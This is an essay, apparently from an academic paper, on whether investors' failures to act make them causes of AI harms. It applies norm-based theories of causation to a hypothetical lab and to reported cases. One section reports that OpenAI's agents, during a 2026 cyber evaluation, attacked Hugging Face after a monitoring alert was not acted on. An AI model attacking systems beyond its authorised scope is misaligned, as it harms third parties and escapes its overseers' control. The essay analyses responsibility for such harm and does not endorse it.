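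Whether it would be normal for the supplier to suspend service depends on the contract. If the contract lets the supplier suspend service when a customer's model poses a serious danger, suspension is a normal way to prevent the harm, and under the normal proposal, failing to suspend can be a cause. Under the categorical claim, which requires the omission itself to be abnormal, that failure is not a cause unless something required a suspension or led people to expect one. If the contract instead obliges the supplier to keep the service running, failing to suspend is not a cause under either test.

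Published commitments can set standards too. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei wrote that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires, and that Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Amodei runs the company and has one of the seven votes on the Class F share. If Anthropic released a model despite serious doubts about its safety, he would break that promise by failing to delay the release.

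The promise may be less firm than it sounds. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic does not intend to slow the whole frontier on its own, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Its investors should therefore expect delays, which supports treating delay as a normal way for the company to prevent harm.

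An outside investor could bind itself in the same way. If a fund publicly promised to use every right it had to oppose dangerous releases, its silence would be abnormal even if no court would enforce the promise. But the promise would not give the fund any new power to stop a release. If the fund held only non-voting shares and the lab would have ignored its objections, the harm would have occurred even if the fund had objected.

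### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's decision to run the test is a real case in which to check what rights investors had and what they knew.

The attack happened during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A veto over releases, like the one in the lab case, would not have covered the decision to run or continue the test, and neither would a right to approve mergers or new shares. No published right of Microsoft, SoftBank or any other outside investor covers how OpenAI conducts its evaluations.

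The Safety and Security Committee has a wide enough remit because it governs safety practices across OpenAI, whereas the power to delay launches would not have been enough on its own.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. There is no public evidence that any outside investor knew about the alert before the attack. OpenAI reported briefing the committee on new controls after the attack, but that does not show what its members knew beforehand. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, writes that the choices behind the test "presumably landed on Altman's desk", but this is a guess.

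The decision on 27 June has attracted the most criticism. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour. If stopping the evaluation would have prevented the attack, the attack depended on the failure to stop it. Stopping a test is a normal response to this kind of alert, so under the normal proposal the failure was a cause. Under the categorical claim, a reasonable decision that turned out badly would not be a cause. The failure would count only if the staff departed from some standard, for example if OpenAI's procedures called for a halt.

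On the public evidence, both tests exclude the outside investors. If Microsoft had known about the alert and telephoned OpenAI, it might have persuaded OpenAI to stop the test, so the attack might in principle have depended on Microsoft's silence. But such a call was not a normal way to stop a test, and nobody has identified a duty that required Microsoft to make one.

The committee and the boards are the hardest case. If OpenAI had no reliable way to pass such an alert up to them, their ignorance may result from an earlier omission. Blue Bell's directors faced a similar complaint, that they had no system for learning about food safety. To show that this omission caused the attack, a critic would have to show that a better system would have alerted someone senior in time, and that this person would have stopped the test.

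The Delaware Department of Justice is investigating OpenAI and has served it with a subpoena, a year after approving the company's restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it failed to put proper safeguards and oversight in place and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations, which are against OpenAI and not its investors.

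### The parties in the lab case

Most of the parties in the lab case have rough counterparts at these companies. The shareholder with 0.1% of the votes resembles a public investor in Anthropic, and the cloud supplier with non-voting shares resembles Amazon or Google. The veto holder is closer to OpenAI's safety committee than to any outside investor.

The table assumes that the lab's test report shows the danger and that four of the seven directors could vote to stop the release. The categorical claim gives only a necessary condition, so an omission that meets that condition "can be" a cause. The normal proposal applies only where the harm depends on the omission.

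| Party | Power | Does the harm depend on its inaction? | Duty to act | Normal proposal | Categorical claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto holder that must object to dangerous releases | Can stop the release alone | Yes | Yes, under its agreement | Cause | Can be a cause |
| Veto holder free to object or stay silent | Can stop the release alone | Yes | None | Cause | Not a cause |
| Fund that appoints two directors | Chooses the directors but cannot instruct them | No | None as a shareholder | Not a cause | Not a cause |
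| The fund's two directors | Two of seven votes | Only if they would have won over two colleagues | Yes, oversight of the lab | Cause if they would have won them over | Can be a cause if they would have won them over |
| Cloud supplier with non-voting shares | Can refuse service | Only if the lab could not switch in time | None from its shares; its contract may impose one | Cause if the harm depends on it and the contract allows suspension for danger | Can be a cause if the harm depends on it and a contract or promise required suspension |
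| Shareholder with 0.1% of the votes | Almost none | No | None | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Regulator | Can order a halt | Yes | Depends on its legal mandate | Cause | Can be a cause if its mandate required a halt |
| Retired shipowner and the other outsiders | Can each pay the lab to wait | Yes | None | Not a cause | Not a cause |

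## Three difficulties in resting causation on investors' roles

If a written agreement requires the veto holder to object to dangerous releases, both norm-based tests can count its silence as a cause of the harm, and both leave out the retired shipowner. Norms also come from investors' habits, their choices about which powers to buy, and the moral duties they share with everyone else. Each of these can change who counts as a cause, sometimes in ways that look wrong.

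### When investors usually stay silent

Suppose that investors with vetoes almost never use them, even when a test report shows a danger. The veto holder in the lab case could then argue:

1. An omission is a cause only if it is abnormal.
2. What nearly all investors do in a given situation is normal.
3. Nearly all investors in the veto holder's situation stay silent.
4. So its silence was normal and did not cause the harm.

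Premise 1 is the categorical claim. If the argument works, investors as a group can stop being causes of harm by staying passive for long enough.

Premise 2 is true in one sense, because McGrath counts regularities, even accidental ones, among her standards. But the veto holder's silence can be normal for investors and still abnormal under its agreement. If an omission only has to be abnormal by one standard, the breach of the agreement is enough, so the argument works only if what investors usually do outweighs what the holder has a duty to do.

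The normal proposal avoids the argument because it depends on whether an objection is a normal way to stop a release, not on whether silence is normal. Suppose that labs have attempted 100 dangerous releases, that investors vetoed three of them, and that nobody stopped the other 97. Silence is then normal, but an objection is also a normal way to stop a release, because every release that was stopped was stopped by one. If nobody has ever used a veto, these frequencies don't help, and the proposal has to rely on the lab's rules providing for objections, which would be enough for McGrath.

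Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, offer a way to decide between custom and duty. They criticise Halpern and Hitchcock for putting frequencies and rules into a single ranking. In their own theory, each event has a probability, and a rule can add a second number, which is how probable the event would be if people behaved as they should. When we judge causes, the second number replaces the first. In simplified form, the strength of a cause is:

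strength = P(no effect without the cause) × P(the cause does not happen)

In the story about the receptionist's pens, they set the probability that a professor takes a pen at 0.7 and that an assistant does at 0.8. Each pen made the difference, so the first factor is 1 in both cases. The assistant's action then has a strength of 0.2. The professor's would have a strength of 0.3 based on frequency alone, which is only slightly higher, but a strict rule against professors taking pens replaces 0.7 with 0 and raises the strength to 1.

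If investors stay silent 97% of the time, the same calculation assigns a strength of 0.03 to the silence of a holder that is free to object. If the holder has a strict duty to object, its silence has a strength of 1, because custom affects the result only where there is no rule.

The theory also gives a reason to doubt that typical events are never causes, whatever the rules. Suppose a contestant wins a car if she rolls less than 7 on a ten-sided die, and otherwise has almost no chance of winning. She rolls a 4. Her roll clearly caused her to win, even though a winning roll was more likely than not. Beckers and Vennekens argue that Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking wrongly implies that it didn't, because the ranking ignores possibilities that are less normal than what happened. On Beckers and Vennekens's own theory, the roll is a cause with a strength of about 0.4. Vaassen makes the related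 point that the release of the hammer causes a gun to fire even in a world where most guns are uncocked. It would be similarly strange if what unrelated investors did at other labs affected whether this investor's silence caused this harm.

The evidence about ordinary judgements also favours duty over custom, though not strongly. *Graded Causation and Defaults* reports that when Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the pen experiment in 2010, the professor scored 4.05 out of 7 and the assistant 2.51, although both groups usually took pens. When they changed the story to allow the professor to take a pen, the scores were 3.0 and 3.53. The rule therefore seems to explain the professor's higher rating, but 4.05 is barely above the neutral point.

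In that story, the receptionist also kept sending emails to remind the professors of the rule. At the lab, it may be years since anyone mentioned the duty to object. If the lab and the veto holder have both long treated silence as acceptable, the holder can argue that the duty has lapsed. But the holder would have to show this using its own agreement and dealings with the lab, and the habits of other investors would not be enough.

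People easily infer what they ought to do from what most people do. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of schools that forced left-handed children to write with their right hands. Some customs do set a standard of conduct because the people who follow them expect others to do the same, as in Vaassen's example of wearing a yarmulke in a synagogue. Investors' silence would be a custom of this kind only if other investors thought it wrong to object.

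So custom does not clear a veto holder that still has a duty to object.

### Giving up the vote

An investor can also avoid a duty to use a power by not having the power. Suppose the lab offers a fund a choice between shares that carry a veto and a duty to object to dangerous releases, and slightly cheaper shares with no vote. The fund buys the cheaper shares, the lab drops the veto from its rules, and the harmful release goes ahead.

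The lab would have ignored an objection from the fund, so the fund's silence during the ten days before the release made no difference and is not a cause on the but-for test or either norm-based test. But if the fund had accepted the veto and overlooked a single notice, its silence would have been a cause. The accounts seem to favour investors who make sure their inaction can't make a difference.

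This is the right answer about the fund's silence, but the fund also declined the veto. Let K be 1 if the fund takes the veto, and D be 1 if it would use a veto against a dangerous release:

H = R(1 − KD)

K is actually 0, so the harm occurs whatever the value of D. If D is 1, changing K to 1 prevents the harm, so the harm depends on the fund's refusal of the veto. If D is 0, the fund would have ignored the notice anyway, so its refusal made no difference. The refusal can therefore be a cause only if the fund is careful. This is odd, but a careless fund would not have used the veto to protect anyone.

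The norm-based tests also require a norm that bears on the refusal. The categorical claim requires that the fund was supposed to take the veto, and the normal proposal requires that taking it was a normal way to prevent the harm. Usually neither is true. Greasley observes that nobody can be an air traffic controller without telling pilots when they are too close to other aircraft. But someone who turns down the job does not fail to warn the pilots, and a fund that declines the role of veto holder likewise does not take on its duties.

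A critic could appeal to McGrath's case of Alice, who goes on holiday without arranging for anyone to water her plant. Her failure is a cause of its death because houseplants are supposed to be watered, either by their owners or by someone the owners get to do it. If the owners of a lab are supposed to make sure that somebody can stop a dangerous release, an owner who leaves nobody with that power is like Alice. But the comparison fits the lab's managers better than the fund. The managers wrote the rules, offered shares without a veto and then left the lab without one. The fund is more like a visitor who could have offered to look after the plant.

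The critic has a better case if the fund already held the veto and gave it up. Greasley counts volunteering to guard against a harm as one way of becoming personally connected to it. If the fund traded its veto for cheaper shares just before a release it had reason to fear, it would resemble a lifeguard who resigns while a swimmer is in trouble. A promise to keep the veto would also make the trade abnormal.

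Buying the shares is a separate matter because it is an act. Whether or not the shares carried votes, the harm depends on the investment if the lab could not have trained the model without the fund's money, but not if another investor would have provided the same money.

This reply works where the fund gave up a power it was supposed to keep. An investor that never had a veto, and never promised to get one, still does not count as a cause by omission. A legislature that wanted large investors to act as a check on labs could require them to hold a veto and use it, but without such a rule, an account of causation cannot create that duty.

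### Switching off the computers

Suppose the investor without a vote is the lab's cloud supplier, and the lab cannot move to other computers in time. The investor could stop the release as surely by switching off the machines as by a veto, but the contract forbids this unless the lab fails to pay.

The supplier's ability to cut off the lab is a poor substitute for a vote, because the supplier would have to break its contract and perhaps pay damages, whereas a veto holder is entitled to object.

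But McGrath needs only one standard, and standards other than the contract may apply. In her example, a bank customer asks a teller for the combination of the safe. A truthful answer would be correct by the standards of questions and answers but incorrect by the bank's. Similarly, if many lives are at stake, morality could require the supplier to switch off the machines even though this would break the contract. The supplier's failure to switch them off would then be a cause on the normal proposal.

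It is also unclear whether the supplier's conduct is an omission. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath is doing something or merely not breathing. Likewise, one can describe the supplier as not suspending its service or as running the computers that release the model. Greasley says that an anaesthetist's failure to notice that a patient's oxygen pipe has come loose is as much a case of practising medicine badly as an omission. If running the computers is an act on which the harm depends, the supplier's lack of a vote is no defence.

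### When everyone has a duty

If morality can require a supplier to prevent a catastrophe, it may require the same of people with no connection to the lab. The argument is:

1. Anyone who can easily prevent a catastrophe morally ought to do so.
2. If a harm depends on someone's failure to prevent it, and that person morally ought to have prevented it, the failure is a cause.
3. The harm at the lab was a catastrophe that any of the 3,000 wealthy outsiders could easily have prevented.
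4. So the inaction of all 3,000 outsiders was a cause.

Norm-based accounts were meant to exclude these people, but it is hard for their defenders to reject premise 2. McGrath denies that a moral duty is *necessary* for causation by omission, but she allows that it might be sufficient where the effect depends on the omission. In setting out McGrath's view, Halpern and Hitchcock describe a neighbour who promised nothing but saw the flowers wilting and could easily have watered them. They say we might count her failure as a cause too. Henne and colleagues point out that McGrath's account allows several omissions to cause the same event, so it does not limit how many people's omissions can count as causes.

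Premise 3 is weaker, because paying the lab to wait would be very expensive and most of the outsiders have never heard of the release. Greasley discusses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of a "Bad Samaritan", a stranger who is to blame for not helping someone in danger when he could have done so without unreasonable cost or risk. She thinks the law could impose a duty of easy rescue if the danger is obvious to the stranger, it is obvious that the cost is reasonable, and the stranger is specially placed to help. None of these conditions holds for the retired shipowner.

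The argument therefore fails for the original outsiders, but its first two premises still apply to anyone who can easily prevent the harm.

### One phone call

Suppose a retired engineer with no tie to the lab learns from a former colleague that the lab's test report shows a lethal fault. She knows that the regulator would halt the release if she made one phone call to report the fault, and that nobody else will call.

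The veto holder has also read the report. Its agreement requires it to object to dangerous releases, but also to buy out the other investors if it objects, which would bankrupt it. Neither of them acts. The harm depends on both omissions, since either the call or the objection would have prevented it.

We could exclude the outsiders by counting only duties that come with a role, such as those of directors, supervisors and veto holders. The veto holder's silence would then be a cause, but the engineer's would not. This rule is easy to apply because we can usually identify a party's role before asking what it caused. Greasley also agrees with Simester that not every harm can be everyone's business. He worries that treating everyone who fails to pick up a piece of litter like the person who dropped it would weaken our sense of what the litterer did.

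But an account that accepts the standards for alarm clocks and houseplants needs a reason to exclude ordinary morality. A defender could say that norms are meant to single out particular people, which a duty everyone has doesn't do. That is a good reason to ignore a vague duty to make the world safer, but it doesn't apply to the engineer, because she is the only outsider who knows about the fault and can stop the release with a call.

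The rule also gives the wrong result about the engineer. Greasley recalls Judith Thomson's example of a dying woman whom the actor Henry Fonda could save by crossing the room and putting his hand on her forehead. No role requires him to do this, but if he refuses, it is hard to believe that his refusal has nothing to do with her death. The engineer is in much the same position. A legislature might have good reasons to make only people with role duties pay for a harm, but those reasons would be about liability rather than causation.

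Another reply is to count the outsiders as causes and grade them by the strength of the norm. Beckers and Vennekens's formula can illustrate this. Suppose the agreement requires the veto holder to object, whatever the holder would lose by objecting. The holder's silence then has a strength of 1. If a decent person in the engineer's position would almost certainly call, her silence has a strength close to 1. If one shipowner in 1,000 would give away a fortune to delay a release, the shipowner's inaction has a strength of 0.001.

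These numbers put the parties in a sensible order, but they still leave too many causes. Beckers and Vennekens count anything with a strength above zero as a cause, so the shipowner is still a slight cause. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking can exclude him, but it may not determine whether the veto holder or the engineer is the better cause, since their duties involve different kinds of norm.

The cost of objecting raises a further problem for grading. Few investors would bankrupt themselves to stop a release, so the cost may reduce a veto holder's blame, or excuse it altogether if the agreement allows for such cases. But the cost doesn't change whether an objection would have prevented the harm. If we also use it to lower the holder's grade as a cause, we count the same excuse twice.

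The third reply, which seems best, is to accept that a few capable outsiders are causes. Greasley argues that being the only person able to make an easy rescue is a personal connection to the harm, like having caused the danger or having promised to guard against it. On this view, the engineer's silence is a cause because a norm required *her* to call. The veto holder's silence is also a cause.

This reply makes knowledge matter differently for the engineer and the veto holder. If the engineer had never heard of the fault, she would have had no duty to call, and her silence would not be a cause. A veto holder that leaves the lab's notice unopened is still a cause, because its duty includes reading the notice. So knowledge matters when the duty depends on it, but it is not a separate condition for causation.

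The case is harder if all 3,000 outsiders know what the engineer knows and any of them could make the call. Greasley thinks that having too many bystanders can leave none of them with a clear duty to help. On a packed beach, it may not be clear to anyone that it falls to them to save a swimmer. But people on a beach may have only seconds to decide, and the outsiders have ten days. By the ninth day, an outsider who can see that nobody has called has much less reason to leave it to someone else. If all 3,000 still do nothing, it does not seem absurd to call each of them a cause. It was absurd to say this of the Queen because she had no reason to water the plant.

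The reply is harder to defend when the chance to help keeps returning. McGrath describes Jim, who knows that sending $40 to Oxfam will save a child's life but doesn't send it. If he morally ought to send the money, his failure may be a cause of the child's death, and the same would be true of anyone else in his position, every time. Greasley answers that a single easy rescue is a small burden, while a duty to prevent harm whenever one can would be too demanding. This limits the duty, but she admits that it is not easy to say how many easy rescues the law can require. If dangerous releases became common and the engineer heard about each of them, at some point she could reasonably stop calling, and it is unclear when her silence would stop being a cause.
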